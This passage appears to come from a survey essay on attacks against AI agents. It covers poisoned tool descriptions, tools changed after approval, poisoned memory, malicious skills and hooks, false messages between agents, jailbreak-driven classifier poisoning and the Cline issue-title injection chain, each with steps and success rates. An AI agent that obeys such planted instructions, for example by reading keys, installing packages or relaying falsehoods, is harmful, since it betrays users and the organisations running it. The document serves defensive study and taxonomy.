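The attacker's text enters at step 3, before any tool call. Suppose a tool is presented as a security checker, and its description says that the agent must read the user's private login key before any work on files. When the user later asks for a new file, the agent reads the key with its ordinary file tool. The poisoned tool never runs, so a record of tool calls would include only the trusted file tool.

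The best-known test of this attack, *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), is now mainly of historical interest. It placed poisoned tools beside the genuine tools of 45 real MCP servers and tried 1,348 cases on 20 model configurations. The attack succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% of the time on OpenAI's o1-mini. Tool descriptions that made the model change one input of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded more often than those that made it take an extra action. Every model refused in less than 3% of cases.

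Wang, Gao and colleagues also took instructions from a benchmark that places hostile text in a tool's *results* and moved them into tool descriptions. On one small model, the moved instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for instructions written for descriptions. The moved instructions specified an action but not when to take it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position. It still suggests that an attacker with tool access has to write different instructions from an attacker with content access, which is another reason to classify the two channels separately.

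Agents often work through many rounds of tool calls, and a tool description read at the start may have lost its influence by the seventh round. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, tested this with a malicious tool disguised as a repair service for garbled text. Its description included an instruction to call the tool whenever such text appeared. The team used seven tasks of 6 to 10 rounds and repeated each task with the garbled text in a different round, for 52 runs in total.

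With a plainly written attack, the agent called the tool in 4 of the 52 runs on Qwen-2.5-7B and in 38 on Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model seemed to overlook the garbled text. When the researchers started its reasoning with a phrase about corrupted text, the attack worked about 90% of the time, even in late rounds. They then used an automated search to find a garbled string that made the model write such a phrase by itself. This raised the totals to 39 runs on Qwen and 47 on Llama.

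Both models are small and old, although Zhou and colleagues report that the strings still worked against newer ones, including GPT-5.5. The number of tools matters more, and most tests gave the agent only two or three. In one task, a string tuned for three tools worked in 4 of 6 runs when the agent had five tools, 2 of 6 when it had eight and none when it had twenty. A string tuned for twenty tools worked in 4 of 6 runs, so the attacker has to guess roughly how many tools the victim uses.

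The garbled-text attack needs access to {tool, content}, because someone has to plant the string where the agent will find it. In another version, the malicious tool claims to resolve contradictions, and its description already contains the string. If contradictory results occur naturally, the attacker needs access only to {tool}, much as a backdoor with a naturally occurring trigger needs access only to training data.

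### Tools that change after approval

A user normally approves a tool once, but its server can change it at any time. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) demonstrates an attack in which a server added a hostile instruction to a file-listing tool's description after the user had approved the tool in the same session. The protocol did not signal the change.

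Harmless changes to tool servers are common, which makes a hostile change hard to spot. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 370 had moved their internet endpoint to a different host under the same name. The registry doesn't record tool descriptions, so nobody can use it to check whether a description has changed. Version numbers don't reliably reveal changes either. *ProbeID* (2026) followed tools on 16 servers for 77 days and found seven that behaved differently even though the recorded server versions stayed the same.

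A tool update can also give an agent new powers without any hostile text. Desktop Commander lets agents run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, the agent supplied a command and a time limit. In version 0.1.35, it could also choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Old calls still worked, but a user who had written safety rules for one shell could no longer rely on them. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that asks for approval again after such a change, though it could not determine the behaviour of two. In 604 releases of 39 servers, it found at least 76 changes that kept old calls working but added or widened an input that affects what the agent acts on, where data goes or how a command runs.

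This affects the entry for retained control, although none of it shows that the developers meant harm. If a user approved the March version of a tool and the April version stole a file, the entry should not be "review", because the user did not review the theft.

### Memory that acts in a later session

A note planted in an agent's memory stays unused until the agent looks it up, as with the stranger's email that arrived in March and leaked a contract in April. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) explains that an ordinary request, such as to schedule a meeting, can make the agent retrieve the note and follow it as a trusted memory. Commercial assistants have this weakness too. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store false memories about their users.

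In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how a planted note affects an agent's later work. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna carried out series of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, each task in a new session. The researchers added hostile text to one tool result in the first session and did not intervene again. They repeated this with five memory systems, which differ in how they summarise, link and search their notes.

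The note can cause harm in a later task only if the agent retrieves it and then acts on it. With A-MEM, one of the five systems, the agent retrieves the note in 90% of later tasks and acts on it in 23% of those, so the attack affects about 21% of later tasks (0.90 × 0.23).

| Memory system | Later tasks in which the agent retrieved the note | Share of these in which it acted | Later tasks affected | Series affected at least once | The same, with optimised text |
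|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% | 67% |
| Letta | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% | 51% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% | 30% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% | 40% |

For the last column, the team had another model repeatedly rewrite the hostile text to suit each memory system. Letta retrieved the new text only slightly more often (in 72% of later tasks), but the agent acted on it 64% of the time instead of 24%.

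Because of the delay, a test that stops after the first session can make the agent look safer than it is. With Graphiti and the optimised text, the agent did what the attacker wanted in only 4% of the sessions in which it first read the text, but 30% of the series were affected later.

All these series began with an empty memory. The team also ran series with mixed types of task after loading about 50 harmless past conversations, so the planted note had to compete with many others. The share of series affected then ranged from none with Letta to 45% with Memora. Memora and A-MEM were the most affected and also gave the most accurate answers to questions about the old conversations. With only five systems this could be chance, but it fits the warning in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that saving and retrieving notes aggressively helps an agent with long tasks but also helps an attacker.

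Deleting the original note may not be enough, because an agent that obeys it may save a record of what it did that also contains the instruction. With A-MEM and the optimised text, 63% of the later tasks in which the agent retrieved hostile material involved notes it had written or rewritten after the attack. A company that wants to undo the damage has to find those notes too.

### Malicious skills and packages

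Skills can carry instructions for the model, ordinary program code or both. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 published skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. One actor accounted for 54.1% of the observed activity. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

Most known malicious skills work by getting malware installed and have little to do with fooling a model. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examines 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a public skill marketplace. In 607 of them, a harmless-looking task required the user or agent to first install something else, which was the malware. Most of the sample comes from a few large campaigns, so the next campaign could change these proportions.

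A plugin can also turn malicious in an update. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, studied hooks, which are settings that make the software around a model run a command whenever a certain event occurs, such as the start of a session. Their attack has four steps:

1. The attacker publishes a harmless plugin, and people install it.
2. He publishes an update that adds a hook.
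3. The victim's software loads the update. In Claude Code, the researchers found, this happened without any notice of the new hook.
4. The event occurs and the software runs the attacker's command. The model doesn't choose the command and may never see it.

The team ran this attack 1,000 times on seven agent programs with five language models, and confirmed the intended effect in 77.0% of runs. No model explicitly blocked it. In every run the plugin was already installed and the update delivered, so the figure doesn't account for the attacker's hardest job, getting people to install the plugin.

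Attackers can deliver a poisoned description and a poisoned hook in similar packages, but training the model to recognise hostile instructions could help only against the description, because the hook doesn't have to mislead the model. Both attackers have tool access, so an analyst should record separately whether an attack has to mislead a model.

### False messages between agents

Agents that work together often treat each other's messages as trusted analysis or approval, according to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026). In one example, a compromised agent labels its messages as coming from a security auditor, and the user's screen displays them with a trust badge.

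An attacker may not need to compromise an agent to spread false information through it. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), agents negotiated schedules on behalf of a professor, teaching assistants and students. The models refused direct requests to deceive the others. But a person could give their own agent false information as fact, and the agent would pass it on as true.

There is little evidence on how well such lies work. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) placed one attacker in groups of six agents. In one example, the agents had to choose which tool would send a text message, and a central agent exchanged answers with the other five. All five honest agents, including the central one, began with the right answer. After one round, the central agent had adopted the attacker's wrong answer.

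The study found that the agents' beliefs changed much as the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts. In this model of human opinion, each person mixes a fixed first opinion with what the neighbours currently think. Suppose each honest agent gives weight *s* to its neighbours and 1 − *s* to its own first view, and the central agent listens to all five others equally. The four honest outer agents hear only the central one. If the attacker never changes his mind, the central agent's belief in the wrong answer, *h*, settles where

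*h* = *s*(1 + 4*sh*)/5, which gives *h* = *s*/(5 − 4*s*²).

The belief settles at 12.5% when *s* = 0.5, 51% when *s* = 0.9 and 100% when *s* = 1. One stubborn agent in six can persuade a group whose other members mostly defer to each other. But in this version, the central agent's belief could not exceed 20% after one round. The real central agent switched at once, so it must have given the attacker far more weight than it gave each honest agent, perhaps because the attacker's answer came with a more elaborate argument.

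*Where Reliability Lives* (2026) measured the effect of trust by feeding the same falsehood to simulated agents that differed only in whether they were set to trust its source. Those that trusted it wasted about 900 actions per run over a simulated week, while those that distrusted it wasted none. The falsehood came from an outside information service rather than another agent, so the result only suggests what a lying agent could do. *MESA* (2026) offers a more direct method, replacing the messages on one link between agents at a time with false information and tracking the consequences. It also shows why a record should name the link, since an attacker who can write to one agent may have no way to reach the rest.

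### Placing the four routes

In the entries below, the agent can send mail and use a company's files, and it acts without asking for approval at each step. The user or the company that runs the agent is the victim.

| Attack | What the attacker has to obtain | Where his material is when the harm occurs | Retained control | Impact scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tool description | Tool | Tool description | Cannot undo, if a secret leaves | Connected systems |
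| Poisoned memory | Content | Memory (message access) | Only undo for the stored note; depends on the action for the rest | Stored state, or connected systems once the agent acts |
| Malicious skill or hook | Tool | Installed component | Cannot undo, if it steals a key | Connected systems |
| False message from another agent | Message | Message | Interrupt, if somebody notices | One session, or other organisations if they own the deceived agents |

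If a person approves each tool call, the control entry for a misleading description becomes "review", although a changed recipient in an otherwise normal email is easy to miss. Approving calls does not let a person review a hook, because the hook runs outside the agent's normal sequence of tool calls. The scope entries can also rise if an attacker uses a stolen publishing key to send a malicious package to other companies, or if a false message becomes one of the self-replicating prompts described earlier.

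Kim and colleagues classify memory poisoning as an internal attack, but the attacker in Yang and colleagues' study controlled only one piece of text that the agent read. Controlling one piece of text is probably easier than getting a company to install a tool.

### What "agentic exploitation" names

The four routes don't fit in the single row for agentic exploitation in Zhang and colleagues' table because they start from three different channels and range in scope from a single session to several organisations. Some have to mislead a model, but an attack through a hook only requires the software to run as designed.

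The name "agentic exploitation" describes the system under attack more than the attack itself. The eight classes used by Truong-Le and colleagues also suggest this. Their review covers only attacks on agents, yet 76 of its 284 attacks are prompt injections or backdoors, which have their own family names. If an analyst writes "agentic exploitation" on a record, a colleague can tell that the victim was using an agent, but not whether to check the mailbox, the plugins or the memory.

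The harm in these attacks comes from what the agent does, regardless of how the attacker got in. A false bank account number in a chatbot's answer may mislead one reader, while the same number in a payment agent's memory can cause the agent to empty an account. Truong-Le and colleagues found that 52 of the 70 tool attacks are meant to cause an unauthorised action. A team that decides what an agent may send, delete or pay for has reason to study these attacks together, because the same limit on payments applies whether the instruction came from a tool description, an old note or another agent.

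The family is therefore useful for deciding what an agent should be allowed to do, but much less useful for finding out how an attacker got in. A record can serve both purposes if it uses "agent" to describe the system and lists the channel and mechanism separately.

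## Do the three axes rise together, and do defences fail as they rise?

Zhang and colleagues put their five levels in order because they claim that attacker access, victim agency and impact scope all grow from each level to the next, and that defences which work at one level often fail at the next. If both claims hold, a company that gives its email assistant new tools should expect some of its existing defences to stop working, and could judge its exposure from the level alone.

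They also caution that not every attacker progresses through the levels and that the fifth level is mainly a prediction. They think the scheme is valuable mainly because it explains why simpler defences fail against more complex attacks, so the second claim seems to matter more to them than the first.

### Measuring whether access and autonomy rise together

In the published table, all three axes rise with each level. An attack's position on one axis therefore determines its position on the other two, so the three axes carry no more information than one. This pattern may hold for attacks in general, or it may result from the choice of attacks in the table.

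Kendall's rank correlation, named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, measures how well two rankings agree. It looks at every possible pair of attacks. A pair is concordant if the attack with more access also has more autonomy, and discordant if it has less. With *C* concordant pairs, *D* discordant pairs and *N* pairs in all, and no ties, the correlation is

τ = (*C* − *D*) / *N*.

τ is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are largely unrelated. The five published rows form ten pairs, all of them concordant, so τ = 1.

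Two attacks not in the table provide a simple test of whether attacker access and victim control rise together. Poisoning a spam filter requires access to training data, even though the filter does very little on its own. An attacker with only input access can alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it.

| Attack | Access score | Autonomy score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
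| Jailbreaking | 2 | 2 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 3 | 3 |
| Agentic exploitation | 4 | 4 |
| Multi-agent attack | 5 | 5 |
| Poisoned spam filter | 6 | 1 |
| Altered stop sign, self-driving car | 1 | 4 |

These scores are only illustrative. Ranking access from 1 to 6 is an assumption for the sake of argument, because many pairs of attackers have no natural order.

The seven attacks form 21 pairs, of which 11 are concordant, 7 are discordant and 3 are tied on one axis. A version of the measure called tau-b allows for ties:

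τ_b = (*C* − *D*) / √((*N* − *T*₁)(*N* − *T*₂)),

where *T*₁ is the number of pairs tied on access and *T*₂ the number tied on autonomy. Here that gives 4 / √(20 × 19), or about 0.2. Scope does somewhat better. If the poisoned filter scores 3 for stored state and the stop sign scores 1 for one output, tau-b is 0.77 for access and scope, and 0.47 for autonomy and scope.

The two added attacks fall outside the scope of Zhang and colleagues' table, which covers the manipulation of generative systems already in use. Similar exceptions exist within that scope. One is a hidden instruction in an email read by an assistant that can only write summaries (access 3, autonomy 1). Another is an injection typed into an agent that pays bills by itself (access 1, autonomy 4). Adding these two to the published rows, instead of the filter and the stop sign, gives a tau-b of 0.47.

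The result also depends on who ranks the access. Kim and colleagues treat an attacker who can only plant outside material, including poisoned tool descriptions, as more constrained than one who can type to the agent, and as the most constrained kind overall. By their ranking, the attackers at levels 1 and 2 have more access than those at levels 3 and 4, which changes tau-b for these four rows from 1 to −0.82.

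The axes are probably still somewhat connected in real products. Kim and colleagues describe seven dimensions of an agent's design, including its memory, tools and reliance on outside data, and note that these are conceptually separate but can depend on each other in practice. An assistant that acts needs tools, and each tool is another thing an attacker might write to, so new products may gain autonomy and exposure together. Even so, an analyst can't infer a particular attack's autonomy from its access.

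### The original evidence on defences

Zhang and colleagues support their second claim with three now-dated results from older models. First, perplexity filters, which reject text that a language model predicts poorly, catch about 90% of the gibberish-like strings produced by GCG but miss jailbreaks that people write in ordinary prose. Second, on BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections, more capable models were more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.64. The third is the InjecAgent result, in which the success rate against a GPT-4 agent rose from 24% to about 47%.

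None of these results compares the same defence at two levels. GCG and conversational jailbreaks are both at level 2 in the table, so the filter fails within a level. In InjecAgent, the rate rose because the researchers used stronger attacks against the same agent. BIPIA compares models instead of defences. The results fit the second claim, but they fit a simpler one equally well, that defences fail against attacks their designers didn't plan for.

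### Are more capable models easier to hijack?

The usual explanation for BIPIA's correlation is that a model that follows instructions well also follows planted ones well. If this were still true, each new model would make the problem worse.

Recent evidence is mixed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a large public competition, compared attack success with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack (correlation −0.31), but a correlation at least that strong would appear about 30% of the time if the two were unrelated (*p* = 0.3). The model's family and training seemed to matter more than its capability.

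*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models in 5,200 runs. Small models followed the injections 4.2% of the time, large ones 1.2%, and medium-sized and closed-source ones 0.6%. Page format had a comparable effect. Injections succeeded 3.9% of the time when the models received a page as plain text and 1.1% when they received its HTML.

Other tests found no steady trend. In *INFUSE* (2026), attackers hijacked GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%, but GPT-4o-mini, also a small model, in 33.8%. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) found rates of 47.0% for a Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 42.5% for a compressed version of one with 14 billion. A Llama model about as large as the smaller Qwen, and about as accurate on the ordinary task, had a rate of 27.1%.

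A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model resists attacks well. A weak model may fail at the attacker's task for the same reason it fails at the user's. A cautious model may avoid the attack but leave the user's work unfinished. In *INFUSE*, attackers hijacked Claude Haiku 4.5 only 8.4% of the time, but the share of user tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when injections were present.

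BIPIA's correlation therefore no longer holds in general, though the opposite hasn't been established either. Training against known attacks can help. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), 935 planted instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against an agent running on GPT-5.2, with no defences beyond the model's own training.

### Defences that fail without any change of level

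That 0.2% is for attacks with fixed wording. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences' creators had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. The new attacks came from automated methods that propose a text, score the result and revise it, and from a competition with more than 500 human participants. The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

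| Type of defence | Example | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard, the most resistant of four filters | 71% |
| Hidden test | MELON, which reruns the task without the user's request and checks whether the agent takes the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

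MetaSecAlign had let through only 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. In a selected group of scenarios, the human attackers collectively succeeded in every one, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

These attackers had large computing budgets and, in the tests of filters, could see how confident the filter was. A stranger who emails the company would have neither advantage, but if he can get his own copy of the assistant, he can practise on it before sending anything. *AutoDojo* (2026) also found a smaller effect in its own adaptive tests. On coding tasks with GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack and let through 11.7% of the adaptive ones. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 65% to 30%.

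In all these experiments, the fixed and adaptive attacks involved the same attacker access, agent autonomy and possible harm. They differed in the attacker's effort, which isn't on any of the three axes.

A different mechanism can have the same effect. *Agent Data Injection Attacks* compares planted instructions with 108 "data injections", in which a stranger's text passes for trusted data, such as the name of a comment's author. Both arrive in content that the agent reads. Against a GPT-5.2 agent with a range of added defences, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, and data injections up to 50.0%. One filter detected 326 of the 935 planted instructions and none of the data injections.

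Even the place where the agent finds the text can matter. In *LivePI* (2026), injections in email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model, while injections in a group chat worked on every model tested. A company that has tested its assistant only on email therefore can't assume the result applies to chat messages.

Truong-Le and colleagues looked more widely for evidence on defences. Their sources linked particular defences to attacks in 660 cases, but had tested the defence against the attack in only 278 of them. The reviewers rated protection as strong in 32 of the tested cases, partial in 107 and limited in 139. "Strong" meant that the defence dealt with the core of the attack and left it little chance of success under the conditions tested. Since Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had looked nearly perfect in their creators' tests, some of the 32 might fail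 against an adaptive attacker. The sources do not show whether the defence works in the other 382 cases, which they did not test.

These totals show where researchers have put their effort, but not whether protection gets worse at higher levels. Of the 452 defences that Truong-Le and colleagues counted, 388 are meant to prevent or detect an attack, 48 to contain it, and only 16 to help repair the damage or recover afterwards.

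### Training on more attacks

Developers often attack an agent with automated tools, collect the injections that succeed and train the agent to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection produces a safer agent, using two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith succeeded against Qwen3-4B, a small model, in 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and produced 4,282.

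The team trained copies of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. They repeated the experiment with a Llama model and with a second training method, in which the model imitates correct behaviour instead of learning from rewards. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's injections | Trained on PISmith's injections |
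|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but the gap was large in only one of them. The two Llama collections were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections), so only the Qwen comparisons test the effect of a larger collection, and they gave opposite results. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a news report on the study, adds that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The experiment also compares one collection with another, so it doesn't show that training on injections is worse than no training.

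He and colleagues suspect that the tools produce repetitive attacks, since a tool that finds one successful trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, can reword it thousands of times. Their own system, PIPETTE, uses a language model to describe the trick behind each successful injection and breaks the descriptions into recurring elements. It then gives the attack tool an extra reward for a success that the known elements don't explain. PIPETTE collected 8,299 injections from Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other tools. Agents trained on them did better in all four comparisons, with 1 to 8 of the 40 tasks hijacked, so the variety of injections seems to matter more than the number.

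The full PIPETTE system also trains an agent to check that each planned action serves the user's request. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times per task succeeded in at most 10% of tasks on the three models tested this way. But the same attackers succeeded at most 12.5% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues defeated 96% of the time. The two teams may have used different versions of MetaSecAlign, and the Llama model in He and colleagues' test was hard to hijack even without a defence (attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time). Still, He and colleagues' attackers wrote their injections with a language model of only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger attacker might do much better against PIPETTE too.

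### Lowering one axis at a time

In practice, a company can lower one of the three axes without giving up the others, so they don't have to rise together. Several defences do this by design instead of trying to recognise hostile text.

CaMeL, a design published in 2025, reduces what an attacker can achieve with content access. The company's payment agent could use it as follows:

1. One model sees only the employee's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program: open the invoice, find the amount and the account number, and make the payment.
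2. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the invoice and supplies the two values.
3. The software around the models labels each value with its origin and checks it against a set of rules before each action. One rule might forbid payments to an account number that came from an email.

A hidden instruction in the invoice can't add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads the invoice. A false account number can still get past the second model, so the company also needs the labels and rules in step 3.

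*Agent Data Injection Attacks* measured the benefits and drawbacks of this design with GPT-5.2 and compared it with other defences. One of these, Progent, applies least privilege, giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. It checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. Another adds random characters to the names of data fields so that an attacker can't easily imitate them.

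| Defence | Data injections that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strictest version | 0% | 36.5% |

The strictest version of CaMeL stopped every attack but also stopped the agent from doing more than half of the work it could otherwise do. Progent stopped about half of the attacks that would have succeeded and reduced the work the agent completed by about five percentage points. A version of CaMeL without labels let through 25.0% of the data injections. A normal version with labels let through 23.1%, because a programming error made it lose some of its labels.

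He and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion much less on simpler models. Qwen3-4B completed 57.7% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL and 61.9% without it, while Llama-3.1-8B completed about as many with it as without it. The strictness of the rules may explain much of the difference. The strictest version also tracks indirect influence, such as when untrusted data determines which step comes next, so it blocks more legitimate work.

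A plan written in advance also works only for some jobs, such as paying an invoice. It doesn't work when an employee asks the assistant to do whatever is on Maria's list, because nobody can plan the steps without reading the list. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, including on tasks of this kind, and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time. Defences that control an agent's actions while it runs use up to three times as much computing as an unprotected agent.

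Least privilege limits the agent's autonomy and the spread of harm. One limit, such as a list of approved payees, can work against attacks from several levels. But the limit has to apply in the right place. A system that checks only tool calls would miss a malicious hook, though a sandbox could still contain it.

Another approach limits combinations of abilities. Simon Willison, whom Zhang and colleagues cite, names three conditions that are dangerous together: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Under Meta's similar Rule of Two, from 2025, an agent without human supervision may do at most two of three things in one session: process untrusted input, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally.

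The rule forbids only one of the eight combinations of its three yes-or-no properties, but the company's email assistant needs that one if it is to read strangers' mail, search the shared drive and send replies by itself. Zhang and colleagues note that most useful agents can't avoid this conflict. Following the rule means giving up a function, and a benchmark percentage doesn't capture that loss well. The company might let the assistant draft replies but not send them, or send them only to colleagues. It could also keep automatic replies but cut off access to the shared drive. If the company relies on the exception for human supervision instead, the protection depends on how carefully someone reads the approval prompts.

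Willison's three conditions describe how data gets stolen, so they don't cover every harm. A fraudulent invoice can make an agent pay the wrong account without any secret leaving the company. Meta's version covers this case if the company counts the payment system as sensitive, because the agent would then have all three properties: it reads a stranger's invoice, has access to the payment system and can move money.

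## How should an attack that is several types at once be recorded?

A limit on what an agent may send or pay for can stop one step of an attack after several others have succeeded. Those steps may have used different kinds of access and harmed different people, but a record with one entry per axis can describe only one step. How much this matters depends on why the attack seems to belong to more than one family.

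### Three kinds of overlap

Some attacks are a single step that fits two types. If an attacker adds notes to a malicious script to mislead an AI auditor, the notes are both a prompt injection and an evasion. The access, control and scope are the same for both types, so the attack can be recorded once, under both names.

A single placement can't describe a chain, in which the attacker takes several steps from different families and each step makes the next one possible. For example, a hidden instruction might get an agent to install a program that steals a key, and the attacker could then use the key to get into another company's systems.

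An attacker can also use one family of attack to set up another. Most backdoors work this way, since the attacker poisons the training data first and presents the trigger later. Unlike a step in a chain, the first attack leaves a lasting weakness that somebody else may exploit months later, or that nobody may ever exploit, so two linked records suit this case better than one.

### A jailbreak that poisons the defence against jailbreaks

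Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, studied a set-up attack on a defence called Rapid Response, which Anthropic has adopted in its safeguards. When a new jailbreak gets past the classifier that screens prompts, the defender has a language model write variants of the jailbreak and retrains the classifier on them. The attack uses three families in turn:

1. The attacker submits a jailbreak that works, so the defender collects it.
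2. The jailbreak also contains a prompt injection aimed at the model that writes the variants. That model produces examples of the attacker's choosing instead.
3. The examples enter the classifier's training data with the label "unsafe", which is data poisoning.

The attacker needed only 18 such jailbreaks to poison about 1% of the 6,000 training examples. In one test, the retrained classifier blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law. In another, it let through 87% of harmful requests that contained a theme the attacker had chosen, compared with 6% for a classifier trained without the poison. The team built its own copy of the system around Meta's Llama Guard 4, so the results don't show how well the attack would work on a company's safeguards.

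If a provider trains its defences on the attacks it catches, anyone who can type a prompt has some access to the training data. Most backdoors require access to both the training data and the prompt, and in this case an attacker can get both by typing prompts.

Huang and colleagues also tested two defences. A filter that inspected the jailbreaks before use missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The other defence used a model trained to resist prompt injection to write the variants, which cut the share of blocked law questions from 98% to zero. An attacker might still get past this defence by adapting the text, as Nasr and colleagues did with a model of the same kind. But the better defence against this poisoning was a defence against prompt injection, which readers could not infer from a record that said only "data poisoning".

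### From a bug report to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the bug reports ("issues") on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue, and the agent could run commands on the temporary computer where it worked. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of what followed, Rizwan (2026) compares this to letting every GitHub user run commands on that computer.

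The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and tried several times to get an answer. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, made it public on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. By then somebody else had apparently used it. The most likely chain has five steps:

1. On 28 January, an unknown person posted an issue with instructions for the agent in its title.
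2. The agent followed them and installed a package that this person controlled. Installing the package ran his program.
3. The agent had no right to change Cline's code, but its computer shared a cache (a store of reusable files) with the job that published a test version every night. The program replaced files in the cache.
4. The nightly job loaded the altered files and leaked the tokens, or keys, for publishing Cline.
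5. On 17 February, somebody used one of the tokens to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool on npm. It also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent that the users had not asked for. Cline replaced the version about eight hours later.

The evidence is strongest for the first and last steps. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered the deleted issue from a public archive, and Cline confirms the release. The steps in between left only traces. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, the agent obeyed every time. He also found signs of tampering in Cline's real nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February, but could not tell how it began. Rizwan writes only that an attacker "could" have used an issue title.

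Bargury thinks the culprit was probably a bug hunter showing what was possible, since the release contained no malware. The release was still an attack, because Cline had not approved it.

| Step | Family | Attacker access | Retained control | Impact scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Issue title instructs the agent | Prompt injection | Content | Interrupt, if a maintainer notices | One session |
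| 2. Agent installs the package | Agentic exploitation | Tool | Interrupt, if a maintainer notices | One session |
| 3. Program alters the cache | Ordinary intrusion | None of the six channels | Only undo, by clearing the cache | Stored state |
| 4. Nightly job leaks the tokens | Ordinary intrusion | None of the six channels | Only undo, by cancelling the tokens | Connected systems |
| 5. Somebody publishes the release | Software supply-chain attack | Model, counting the tool's own code | Only undo, by removing OpenClaw | Other organisations |

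Cline is the victim in the first four rows, and its users are the victims in the fifth. The attacker needed only content and tool access to begin, and a free GitHub account provided both. He gained the other kinds of access during the attack. None of the six channels covers the cache, because it belongs to Cline's publishing system rather than to the agent.

The fourth row also shows that having control in theory may not help a victim. Cline had about two weeks to cancel the stolen tokens. On 9 February it cancelled the tokens for two extension marketplaces but deleted the wrong npm token. The next day, an anonymous emailer told Khan that stolen credentials still worked. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had cancelled them all.

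### Four ways to record the chain

| Method | Record of the Cline incident | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One primary class | Prompt injection, or supply-chain attack | Either how the attacker got in or how the harm reached users |
| Highest value on each axis | Content, tool and model access; only undo; other organisations | Which step had which value |
| List of families | Prompt injection, agentic exploitation, supply-chain attack | The order, and the placements |
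| Ordered sequence | All five rows | Brevity, and easy counting |

Truong-Le and colleagues use the first method. They classify each attack by the mechanism that caused the compromise, regardless of where the damage appears. In one example, a backdoor takes effect when an agent uses a tool. One coder called this a tool attack and another a backdoor. The team chose backdoor, because using the tool only triggered what was already planted.

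The rule is harder to apply to Cline. The attacker got in through the issue title, the agent's freedom to run commands let him start his program, and the release reached the users. The users would have been safe if any one of these steps had been missing, so asking which was necessary doesn't show which was decisive. Truong-Le and colleagues allow an analyst to split an incident if the evidence shows separate attack processes. That would put the injection and the release in separate records, but someone reading only one of them wouldn't learn that the injection led to the release.

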